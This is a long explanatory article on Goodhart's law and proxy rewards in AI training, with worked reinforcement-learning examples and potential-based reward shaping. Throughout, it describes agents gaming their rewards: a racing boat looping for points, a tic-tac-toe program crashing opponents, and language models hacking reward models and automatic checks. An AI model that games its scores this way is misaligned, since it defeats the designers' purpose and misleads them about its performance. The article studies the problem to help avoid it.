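# Goodhart's law and proxy scores in AI training: why clear game scores speed up progress and where they mislead

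## What is Goodhart's law, and what is a proxy in AI training?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people start using it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted it because they train many of their systems to raise a number, such as a game score, a count of correct answers, or a prediction of what a human judge would like. This number is called a proxy because it stands in for something the designers want and often cannot measure directly. When training pushes hard to raise the proxy, the proxy tends to become a less informative measure of what the designers want.

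### Reinforcement learning in one small game

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For example, a program might move a token around a four-by-four board, starting in the top left corner, with an exit in the bottom right. The program is the agent. Everything else, meaning the board, its edges and the rules for what each move does, is the environment. On every turn the agent observes the state (here, the token's square) and takes one of five actions: up, down, left, right or wait. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A table could hold the policy for a game this small, but most modern systems use a neural network to compute it.

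The reward is the number that the agent receives after each action. Say the designers pay 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the game, and 0 for anything else. Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define as the sum of all the rewards in a run of play, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every turn of delay:

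G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, an agent that takes the shortest route of six moves gets a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59 (the first move counts as turn zero). An agent that needs twelve moves gets about 0.31. The discount therefore rewards faster routes without a separate rule about speed. Because the environment or the policy can be random, training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many games. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

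Now suppose the designers guide beginners by putting a coin worth 0.1 on the square to the right of the start, and the coin reappears every turn. An agent that picks up one coin and carries on to the exit earns 0.1 + 0.59 = 0.69. An agent that steps onto the coin's square and waits there forever earns 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1, so waiting is now the optimal policy. The learning algorithm has made no mistake in finding this policy, because the designers wrote a reward that is higher for staying on the board, even though they wanted the token to leave it.

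The true objective is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. The reward they wrote is a proxy for it. Karwowski and colleagues recommend treating reward functions as proxies by default, because a reward can rarely capture a complex real task perfectly. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, such as a robot that carries a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is the formula the designer puts into the system, which might penalize slowness and coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. In the coin game, the ideal specification is "leave the board quickly", the design specification is the rewards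 for the coin and the exit, and the revealed specification is the token stopping one square from where it started.

### From monetary targets to examination results

Goodhart was a policy adviser at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, according to his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. His paper on the results, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

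Central banks had a problem similar to the one in the coin game. They wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so during the early 1970s they began to target an intermediate quantity, some measure of the total money in the economy. Each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust might explain why the relationships weakened in general, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the very measures the banks had chosen as targets, according to his later account in *Goodhart's law* (2018).

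Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, published the papers the following year, and its bibliography lists Goodhart's as the first to mention the law. He later wrote that he had meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", with only limited observation behind it, but he did offer reasons why it might hold. People whose behaviour is governed by a target have an incentive to change how they behave to meet it. The authorities who set the target also like to show success, and may overlook manipulation by others to claim it.

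The version most people quote today came two decades later, from another field. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, restated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took up his phrasing in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examination results. The more a university expects its students to get an upper second, the less that result distinguishes one student from another.

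Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, and it makes a stronger claim. Goodhart described a tendency under pressure, which can be light or heavy. Strathern's wording turns the tendency into a certainty and doesn't mention pressure. This omission matters in machine learning because designers can choose how long and how hard to train on a proxy.

### Four ways for a proxy and a goal to part

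Neither wording explains why the relationship fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which it can. In the paper's basic set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so they select only cases where M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising in this way destroys the statistical relationship between M and G. In a school exam, for example, M is the mark and G is knowledge of the subject.

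Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A mark reflects knowledge plus luck, so a college that admits the students with the highest marks selects for luck as well as knowledge. If knowledge and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount across students, then students who score 20 marks above average owe, on average, 10 of those marks to knowledge and 10 to luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that form part of the world they act on, calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the mark is can adjust their expectations to match. Both descriptions are fair, because the college can correct its estimate of the students it has admitted but cannot tell from the marks alone which of them were lucky. The effect is mild, since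 a higher mark still points to more knowledge.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values of the proxy. Among ordinary pupils, those who finish a test early may well know the material best, but a teacher who gives a prize to the fastest finisher will give it to someone who guessed every answer in two minutes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. Sometimes the proxy is a simplification that fits well only in the range where people first observed it, and sometimes the world behaves differently past some boundary, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register and the reading stops tracking the damage.

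Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that doesn't advance the goal. It can happen without extreme values. A teacher who alters grades raises the proxy M but leaves the goal G unchanged. Drilling general test-taking technique also raises marks, but it makes the differences between students' marks depend less on the traits that used to produce them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example for language models, in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict human judgements, may then learn to favour length, and a system that optimises against it will produce longer answers that are no better. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, choosing an answer that happens to be long is selection, while making an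 answer long is intervention.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. For example, a student who wants the grade but has no interest in the subject copies from a neighbour. The standard illustration is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant repeat while cautioning that it may not have happened. The authorities paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. In this story the bounty created the motive to game the count, whereas in other cases the agent already has its own purpose and exploits its knowledge of the regulator's metric.

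These mechanisms often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. His own explanation, that people adjust their behaviour to meet a target, is closest to the adversarial kind. The coin game has no second party that does this. Training searches through policies and favours those that earn more, so it can arrive at a bad policy without anyone intending to exploit the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) likewise sets adversarial effects aside because it considers its models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and it warns that its results might break down for models that could.

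### Wrong goal, faulty code, or too much read into a number

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a high score through behaviour that the score's designers did not intend. Another term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use in *Specification gaming* (2020) for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving its purpose. They had collected about 60 examples by 2020. Karwowski and colleagues use the term reward gaming, and treat the Goodhart pattern, in which optimising the proxy helps at first but does harm past some point, as a special case of it. An agent can also hack a reward without this initial benefit.

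People use all these terms loosely, and they tend to run together three faults that call for different repairs.

The score may describe the wrong goal. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues recount, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The code worked as written, but the formula left out most of what "stacked" means. The best-known case is a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes the race. Rudner and Toner describe another case, a résumé-screening tool at Amazon. It learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, so it gave high ratings to applicants who resembled them and lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers took several months to notice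 the problem.

A failure can also come from faulty software when the goal is right. Rudner and Toner mention a tic-tac-toe program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. The designers did want it to win, but their set-up counted a crash as a win. Krakovna and colleagues would give little weight to the difference between a faulty goal and faulty software. They see a simulator bug as one more false assumption that the designers built into the task, and real systems have equivalents, such as a security hole in the software that routes traffic. That is a reasonable account of where failures come from, but someone who has to fix one still needs to know whether to patch the program or rethink the reward. The difference also affects how soon people notice the failure. Rudner and Toner observe that simulator bugs usually become obvious well before deployment, while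 a subtly wrong goal may show only after a long time or at large scale.

The remaining fault is in how people interpret the score. A chess program that wins every game has done what the score records, without exploiting a loophole in the rules, but someone who concludes that it is good at planning in general has gone beyond the evidence. What a score is evidence for depends on the question. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari video games to compare learning algorithms, it hardly matters whether an agent succeeds through a loophole, since they want to know how well the algorithm achieves whatever objective it has. The same score would be poor evidence that the agent plays the game as its makers intended. Correcting this fault requires another test, because rewriting the reward or patching the simulator doesn't help.

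### Why designers use proxies anyway

Proxies are still useful. OpenAI explains in a post on Goodhart's law that it would like to optimise for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, which people can judge only by checking each answer carefully. Checking enough answers for training would take too long, so the company trains a reward model on human preferences and optimises against that model's predictions. A modest amount of this optimisation works. When OpenAI's researchers had a web-browsing model produce four answers to a question and kept the one the reward model scored highest, human judges markedly preferred the results. Rudner and Toner argue that many of machine learning's greatest advances came in tasks with good-enough proxies. Predicting the next word of a text is an imperfect but powerful proxy for responding sensibly to any prompt.

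Goodhart's law does not imply that every proxy fails or that every failure is severe. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on imperfect rewards in many small artificial environments and found that performance on the true objective rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. They call the effect common but not universal. The percentage depends on the environments and rewards they sampled, so it doesn't predict how often the effect will occur in other systems. How much harm to expect depends partly on the proxy's errors. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law, while errors that are occasionally enormous can produce a strong one.

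When the specification is sound, designers hope for the same inventiveness that led the agent to flip the Lego block. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flip with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The specification was sound in this case because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and the rules of Go determine who has won.

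## Why does a clear score speed up the development of a model?

A program that plays Go gets an undisputed result at the end of every game. Few other tasks have a score this clear, meaning one that a computer can produce immediately, cheaply and with few errors. A clear score speeds up development because the algorithm can use it to change the policy during training, and researchers can use it between training runs to decide which version of a system to keep.

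### What a training algorithm does with a grade

After each round of graded attempts, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-graded behaviour becomes more likely. The method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a language model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes the adjustment easy to follow. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and each answer earns a reward r. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

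A = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

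Now suppose the grader makes a mistake one time in five, in either direction. On average it passes 3.2 of the 4 correct answers and 2.4 of the 12 wrong ones, so about 43% of the answers that training reinforces are wrong. On a harder question with one correct answer in 16, about 79% are wrong. Training can still make progress, because a correct answer remains more likely to pass than a wrong one and random mistakes even out over many attempts. But the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

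A slow grader limits how many attempts a model can make. Even DeepSeek's automatic, rule-based grading, which included running the model's programs, took long enough that the company scheduled it to overlap with other stages of training.

### How long it takes to tell two versions apart

Researchers constantly change their systems, and they need to know whether each change helped. Say a new version of a game-playing program wins 55% of its games against the old one. If the versions were equally good, it would win 50%. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Ignoring draws, the number of games needed is

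n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much individual results vary, and 0.05 is the gap to detect.

If a judge who errs 20% of the time decides who won, the new version appears to win 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% of the games. The visible gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, which raises the number of games needed to about 2,200. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e and the number of games by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². The table compares simulated games that take one second with human judgements that take ten minutes.

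| Grader's error rate | Visible gap | Comparisons needed | At one second each | At ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 780 | 13 minutes | 130 hours |
| 20% | 3 points | 2,200 | 37 minutes | 367 hours |
| 40% | 1 point | 19,600 | 5.4 hours | 3,267 hours |

A team with a fast and accurate simulator can therefore test more than 30 changes in an eight-hour day, while a team that relies on one human judge with a 20% error rate needs about 46 working days to test one. Hiring 100 judges would cut this to under four hours, but the team would still pay for 367 hours of work for each change.

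These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge has a consistent preference, such as for longer answers, extra comparisons don't correct for it and only make the team more confident in whichever version writes longer answers.

### Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three conditions

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to solve. Still others are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

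Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality, and the score can rank many solutions from worse to better instead of only passing or failing them. He thinks these properties maximise learning because they let the network make many updates that each carry a lot of signal.

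Designers can also make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a programming problem. This preparation can take a lot of effort. To build test cases for several thousand competition problems, DeepSeek had one of its models write programs that generated candidate inputs. It then used known correct solutions to discard faulty cases, and known incorrect solutions to select the cases that exposed errors.

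Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the same idea in terms of practice. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, he says the environment in which a system learns has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the system can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can grade any attempt.

Wei's list covers checking a solution, while Karpathy's also covers attempting one. For example, a company can measure the profit from a product launch to the cent, but it can't launch the same product to the same customers a thousand times. In a later post, which Willison also quotes, Karpathy gives verifiable rewards as one of two reasons AI has made "dramatic strides" in technical work such as coding.

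A commentary published by O'Reilly agrees with the direction of Karpathy's argument but warns that verification could prove harder than training the models. The evidence for Wei's law is also weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them, but he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If nearly every well-known benchmark is verifiable, their record can't show how much faster progress is on verifiable tasks than on others. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so its defenders could explain away almost any failure by calling the task impossible.

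### The record in Atari and board games

Atari video games met most of these conditions once *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced free software that lets a program play them. The program's reward is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. One command restarts the game, and another saves its exact state so the user can return to it later.

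The console shows 60 frames a second, but the software can emulate up to 6,000. Bellemare and colleagues trained each learning agent on 5,000 games of at most five minutes each. If every game had run its full length, this would have taken more than 17 days in real time and a little over four hours at full speed, not counting the time the agent needs to choose its moves.

"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" proposed comparing methods fairly by tuning each one on a few games and then testing it on games it has not encountered. The paper used five games for tuning and 50 for testing. One of its methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five and much worse on the rest.

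The best-known early success was the deep Q-network, or DQN, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It takes the last four screen images and estimates the return the agent can expect from each joystick action. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

reward just received + γ × the highest estimate for the next state

DQN stores its most recent million steps and trains on random samples from them, so a single step can contribute to many updates. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings on seven games. DQN beat all previous approaches on six of them and a human expert on three.

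Even in games, the raw score was not an ideal training signal, because point sizes vary widely from game to game. Mnih and colleagues therefore counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training. This let the same settings work across games, but the agent could no longer tell a large gain from a small one.

Because the games and the software were public, other groups could check the results and investigate what produced them. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) rebuilt the system and replicated the results of a larger 2015 study, in which DQN had outperformed humans on most games. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Liang, Machado and colleagues built much simpler linear systems with some of the assumptions in DQN's network to find out which ones mattered for its scores.

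By 2020, researchers were comparing systems on a standard set of 57 games. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported in *Agent57* the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above a human benchmark on all of them. Two strong earlier systems, R2D2 and MuZero, had done so on 52 and 51. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues took MuZero's scores from its published paper, which would make little sense if each group used its own judges.

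These scores measure progress on the games themselves. The overview *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one Atari game could not play another well, and that what high scores show about general ability is a separate question.

Board games offer an even simpler signal. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself (self-play). It was given the rules but no human games to imitate. Its only reward was the result of each game, and it reached a superhuman level in all three.

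But chess and Go had clear results long before AlphaZero in 2017, so its success must also owe something to better algorithms and hardware. The program TD-Gammon learned backgammon through self-play and reached a superhuman level about 20 years before DQN. Mnih and colleagues recount that early attempts to apply the same method to chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. One suggestion was that the dice helped the program explore.

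### From games to mathematics and code

DeepSeek applied the same approach to a language model in 2025. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it took a model that had learned to predict text and trained it, by reinforcement learning alone, on problems with checkable answers. For a mathematics question, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For a programming question, software ran the model's code against test cases. The model also earned a second, equally weighted reward for placing its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek put no other constraint on the reasoning.

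Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program that checks the answers is called a verifier. R1-Zero produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step, which makes 512 graded answers per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. A person who spent ten minutes grading each answer and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 440 years to grade them all.

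During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers also grew longer, and it re-examined its steps more often, although no one had given it examples of how to do this.

DeepSeek could have trained a reward model to judge the reasoning instead. It says it avoided this because it had observed that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the whole process. A fixed rule for comparing two numbers doesn't need retraining as the model changes. But a rule can still have loopholes, and language models have found ways around automatic checks too.

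Scoring answers with rules limited what DeepSeek could train on. It excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. For writing and other general requests it used reward models, but only in the last 400 steps of a later 1,700-step training stage, because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

Software engineering is the most informative case. Unit tests, which check whether parts of a program behave correctly, can grade a bug fix objectively, but they take a long time to run. DeepSeek says that this kept it from using large-scale reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering tasks, and that R1 did not improve hugely on its predecessor there. This fits Wei's view that the speed of checking a solution matters separately from agreement about what counts as a good one. The evidence is only suggestive, because repairing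 a large program differs from solving a competition problem in many other ways.

### When the score stays at zero

A score can be instant, free and indisputable and still give an agent almost nothing to learn from. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of rooms, ladders and traps, became the standard example. Bellemare and colleagues noted in 2012 that it seemed to require planning far beyond their methods. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that in games of this kind, an agent may need hundreds of actions before it sees its first positive reward. Until then, every attempt earns zero, so the agent cannot tell which came closest.

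DeepSeek's formula has the same problem. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the average, so no answer is favored over the others. A model that solves a type of problem 1% of the time will produce 16 wrong answers in a row about 85% of the time. R1-Zero started in a much better position because its base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. DeepSeek notes that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from.

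Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks only mark a solution right or wrong, and suggests averaging over many examples to get a continuous score. This works when the system solves some of the examples, but if it solves none, the average is still zero.

Late rewards cause a related difficulty. In the Atari game Skiing, the player races downhill through gates and gets a five-second penalty for each one missed, but the agent receives its reward only at the end of the run. It has to work out which of its many earlier movements caused the penalty. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed.

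One remedy is to give the agent an additional reward. Agent57 receives a bonus for reaching situations it has not encountered before, which encourages it to explore even while the game's score stays at zero. It learns 32 policies that weigh novelty differently, and another algorithm chooses among them according to the game scores they achieve. Choosing by game score is necessary because novelty is only a proxy for progress in the game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a room that is empty except for one coin, where picking up the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the novelty bonus is large enough, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit every other square.

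Another remedy relies on the ability to reset the game. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) saved states from games played by people and started training from those points. An agent that begins partway through Montezuma's Revenge is more likely to reach a reward by accident. The paper reports substantial improvements over earlier learning methods on this game and on Private Eye, where rewards are also rare. Human experience and a simulator that could start from any saved state made the difference, since the score was the same as before.

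### How much of the progress comes from the score?

Clear scores arrived alongside better algorithms, more computing power and simulators that take little compute to run, and each of these accounts for some of the progress. A few studies change one of these factors but keep the score the same, which helps to show how much factors other than the score matter.

Bellemare and colleagues ran one such comparison in 2012, testing learning agents alongside search agents, which used the emulator to try out sequences of actions before choosing a move. In the game Asterix, the best learning agent averaged 987 points, while the best search agent scored 290,700. Search beat the learning agents and the simple baselines in 49 of the 55 games. Both kinds of agent pursued the same score, but the search agents could consult a perfect simulator at every decision and spent around 15 seconds of computation on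 each.

Better algorithms matter as well. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) improved Agent57 until it passed the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than the original needed. The games and their scores were the same. However, the new agent learned more from each stored experience and used a deeper network, so computation may have fallen by a smaller factor than the number of frames.

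Computing power visibly affected DeepSeek's results. After about 8,200 training steps, the company doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers, and both their length and their accuracy jumped, although the grading rule stayed the same. DeepSeek credits its results to a combination of hard questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient computing resources.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of clear grading, because none of them varies how clear the grading is. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same problems, with a reliable verifier and a fixed computing budget, and reverse a random 10%, 20% or 40% of the grades in separate runs. Other runs would keep the grades accurate but deliver them late, or grade only a fraction of the attempts. The researchers would then use the reliable verifier to test every model on new problems.

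If the runs with noisy grades caught up when given more attempts, roughly in line with the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, accurate grading would mainly save time and money. If they levelled off at a lower accuracy however long they trained, accurate grading would also affect what a model can learn.

A second experiment could separate the effects of algorithms and computing power by training DQN with Agent57's computing budget, and Agent57 with DQN's, on the same 57 games. If DQN still scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, more computing power alone could not explain Agent57's success there.

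## How can an agent score highly without doing what was meant?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to raise its return, whatever behaviour produces it. Designers usually have a particular behaviour in mind and can check that it scores well, but checking that nothing else scores better is much harder, because the agent may find policies they never thought of. The standard example is a boat-racing game.

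### The boat that stayed in the lagoon

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race around a course, and most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. Someone racing normally will hit targets along the way, so the score looks like a reasonable measure of racing. OpenAI assumed it was and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

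The agent that OpenAI trained on this score found an isolated lagoon with three targets, which reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed so that it hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored 20% more than human players on average. That was also more than a boat could score by completing the course in the normal way, so there was no reason to expect more training on the same score to make the agent finish the race.

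Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that designers add to guide an agent towards a distant goal. OpenAI describes the points as the game's score. Researchers who invent a reward know that they may have got it wrong, but a score that comes with the game looks like part of the task.

OpenAI suggested several fixes, including human feedback and training on many similar games. An agent trained on many racing games might infer that the goal is to finish the race. But OpenAI warned that if most of those games give only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent might also treat leaving the road as minor where the stakes are much higher.

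While preparing a collection of more than 1,000 games for research, OpenAI found many besides CoastRunners in which agents collected points instead of completing the game's implicit mission. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) calls this reward farming and shows characters from Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance stuck in endless loops that earn points quickly. In the shooting game Gradius, the score matches the game's purpose more closely, because players earn points for each enemy they shoot and have to survive to keep shooting.

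### How large a bonus would bring the boat home?

An obvious repair is to pay the boat for finishing, and an invented version of the race shows how much this would take. Suppose the boat chooses once, at the start, between the course and the lagoon. The course pays 1 point every 5 steps for 100 steps, and then the race ends. The loop in the lagoon pays 3 points every 10 steps for ever. With a discount factor of γ per step, the returns are:

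course = γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁰⁰

loop = 3γ¹⁰ + 3γ²⁰ + 3γ³⁰ + … = 3γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

With γ at 0.99, the course is worth 12.3 points and the loop 28.4, a gap of 16.1. A finishing bonus would arrive at step 100, so each point of it is worth only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, at the start. For finishing to be worth more than looping, the bonus must exceed 16.1 / 0.366, or about 44 points, which is more than twice the 20 points available from all the targets on the course.

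| Discount per step | Value of the course | Value of the endless loop | Bonus needed | Bonus needed if every run stops at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 1.61 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 0.99 | 12.3 | 28.4 | 44 | 16 |
| 0.999 | 19.0 | 298 | 309 | 10 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the course and the loop are nearly tied, but the bonus has to be enormous because a point at step 100 is worth about 38,000 times less than a point now. At 0.999, the bonus keeps most of its value, but so do the loop's later points, which the boat collects for ever. A time limit removes most of the loop's advantage there, but it makes almost no difference at 0.9, where points after step 100 were already worth almost nothing. Designers who pick a bonus because it looks generous can therefore get the wrong result at either end of the table.

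Real benchmarks have this problem too. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of tasks based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which the player mostly runs to the right. An agent earns points as it advances through a level, for a total of 9,000 at the end. It also earns a completion bonus, which starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to zero over 4,500 timesteps, or about five minutes. According to a footnote, discounting may prevent agents from using this bonus.

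A calculation supports the footnote. One of the paper's agents multiplied future rewards by 0.99 for each timestep of delay, and a timestep lasted a fifteenth of a second. If a level takes 1,000 timesteps, a little over a minute, the bonus is about 778 points. Discounting reduces it to 0.03 points at the start of the level, and ten seconds from the end it is still only about a fifth of its full value.

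### Paying an agent for getting closer

When a goal is too far away for an agent to reach by accident, designers often reward progress towards it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on reward shaping). On each lap it earned a reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty while heading back.

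This story has also changed in the retelling. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe an extra reward for balancing, which could add up to more than the reward for arriving. That could also lead the agent to ride in circles, but the fault Randløv and Alstrøm reported was that there was no penalty for riding away from the goal.

Klassen reduces the problem to a few positions in a row. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, so a move forward earns 2 and a move back still loses 1. Moving forward and then back returns the bicycle to where it started with 1 more point. Without discounting, it can repeat this until it has earned more than it would from any trip to the goal.

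The solution is to charge for lost progress exactly what the agent earned by making it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give the general rule. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which could be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

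F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Klassen's example has no discounting, so γ is 1, and each position has a potential 3 higher than the one before. A move forward still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and then back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

The rule also works with discounting, and for loops of any length. Write s₀ for the starting state, s₁ for the next, and so on. The additional reward from the first move is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second move's additional reward counts for γ times as much, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later state. After T moves the total is

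γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on for ever and the potentials stay bounded, discounting shrinks the first term to zero. If the run ends, the designer makes that term zero by giving the final state a potential of zero. Either way, the shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. An agent that circles for ever receives the same total shaping reward as one that rides straight to the goal, so the shaping cannot change which has the higher return.

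A chess example shows why the potential has to return to zero at the end. Slides from the University of Edinburgh describe a program that earns 1 for winning, plus 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. The program can't collect these extra rewards forever because captured pieces don't come back, but a queen and five pawns are worth as much as a win, so it may score higher by postponing checkmate to take more pieces. If the designer turns the value of the captures into a potential instead, the program still receives a reward for each capture but loses the same total when the game ends.

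Potential-based shaping still gives the learner a hint about where to look. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of future return come from the potentials. Good potentials save time because the learner starts with better estimates. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state would be the highest expected return from that state. Designers seldom know that value, but a rough estimate can work. On a grid where each move loses 1 point and succeeds about 80% of the time, a square 8 steps from the goal might get a potential of −8 / 0.8, or −10.

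Other forms of shaping offer no such guarantee. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other forms of shaping may still work, but someone has to check each case.

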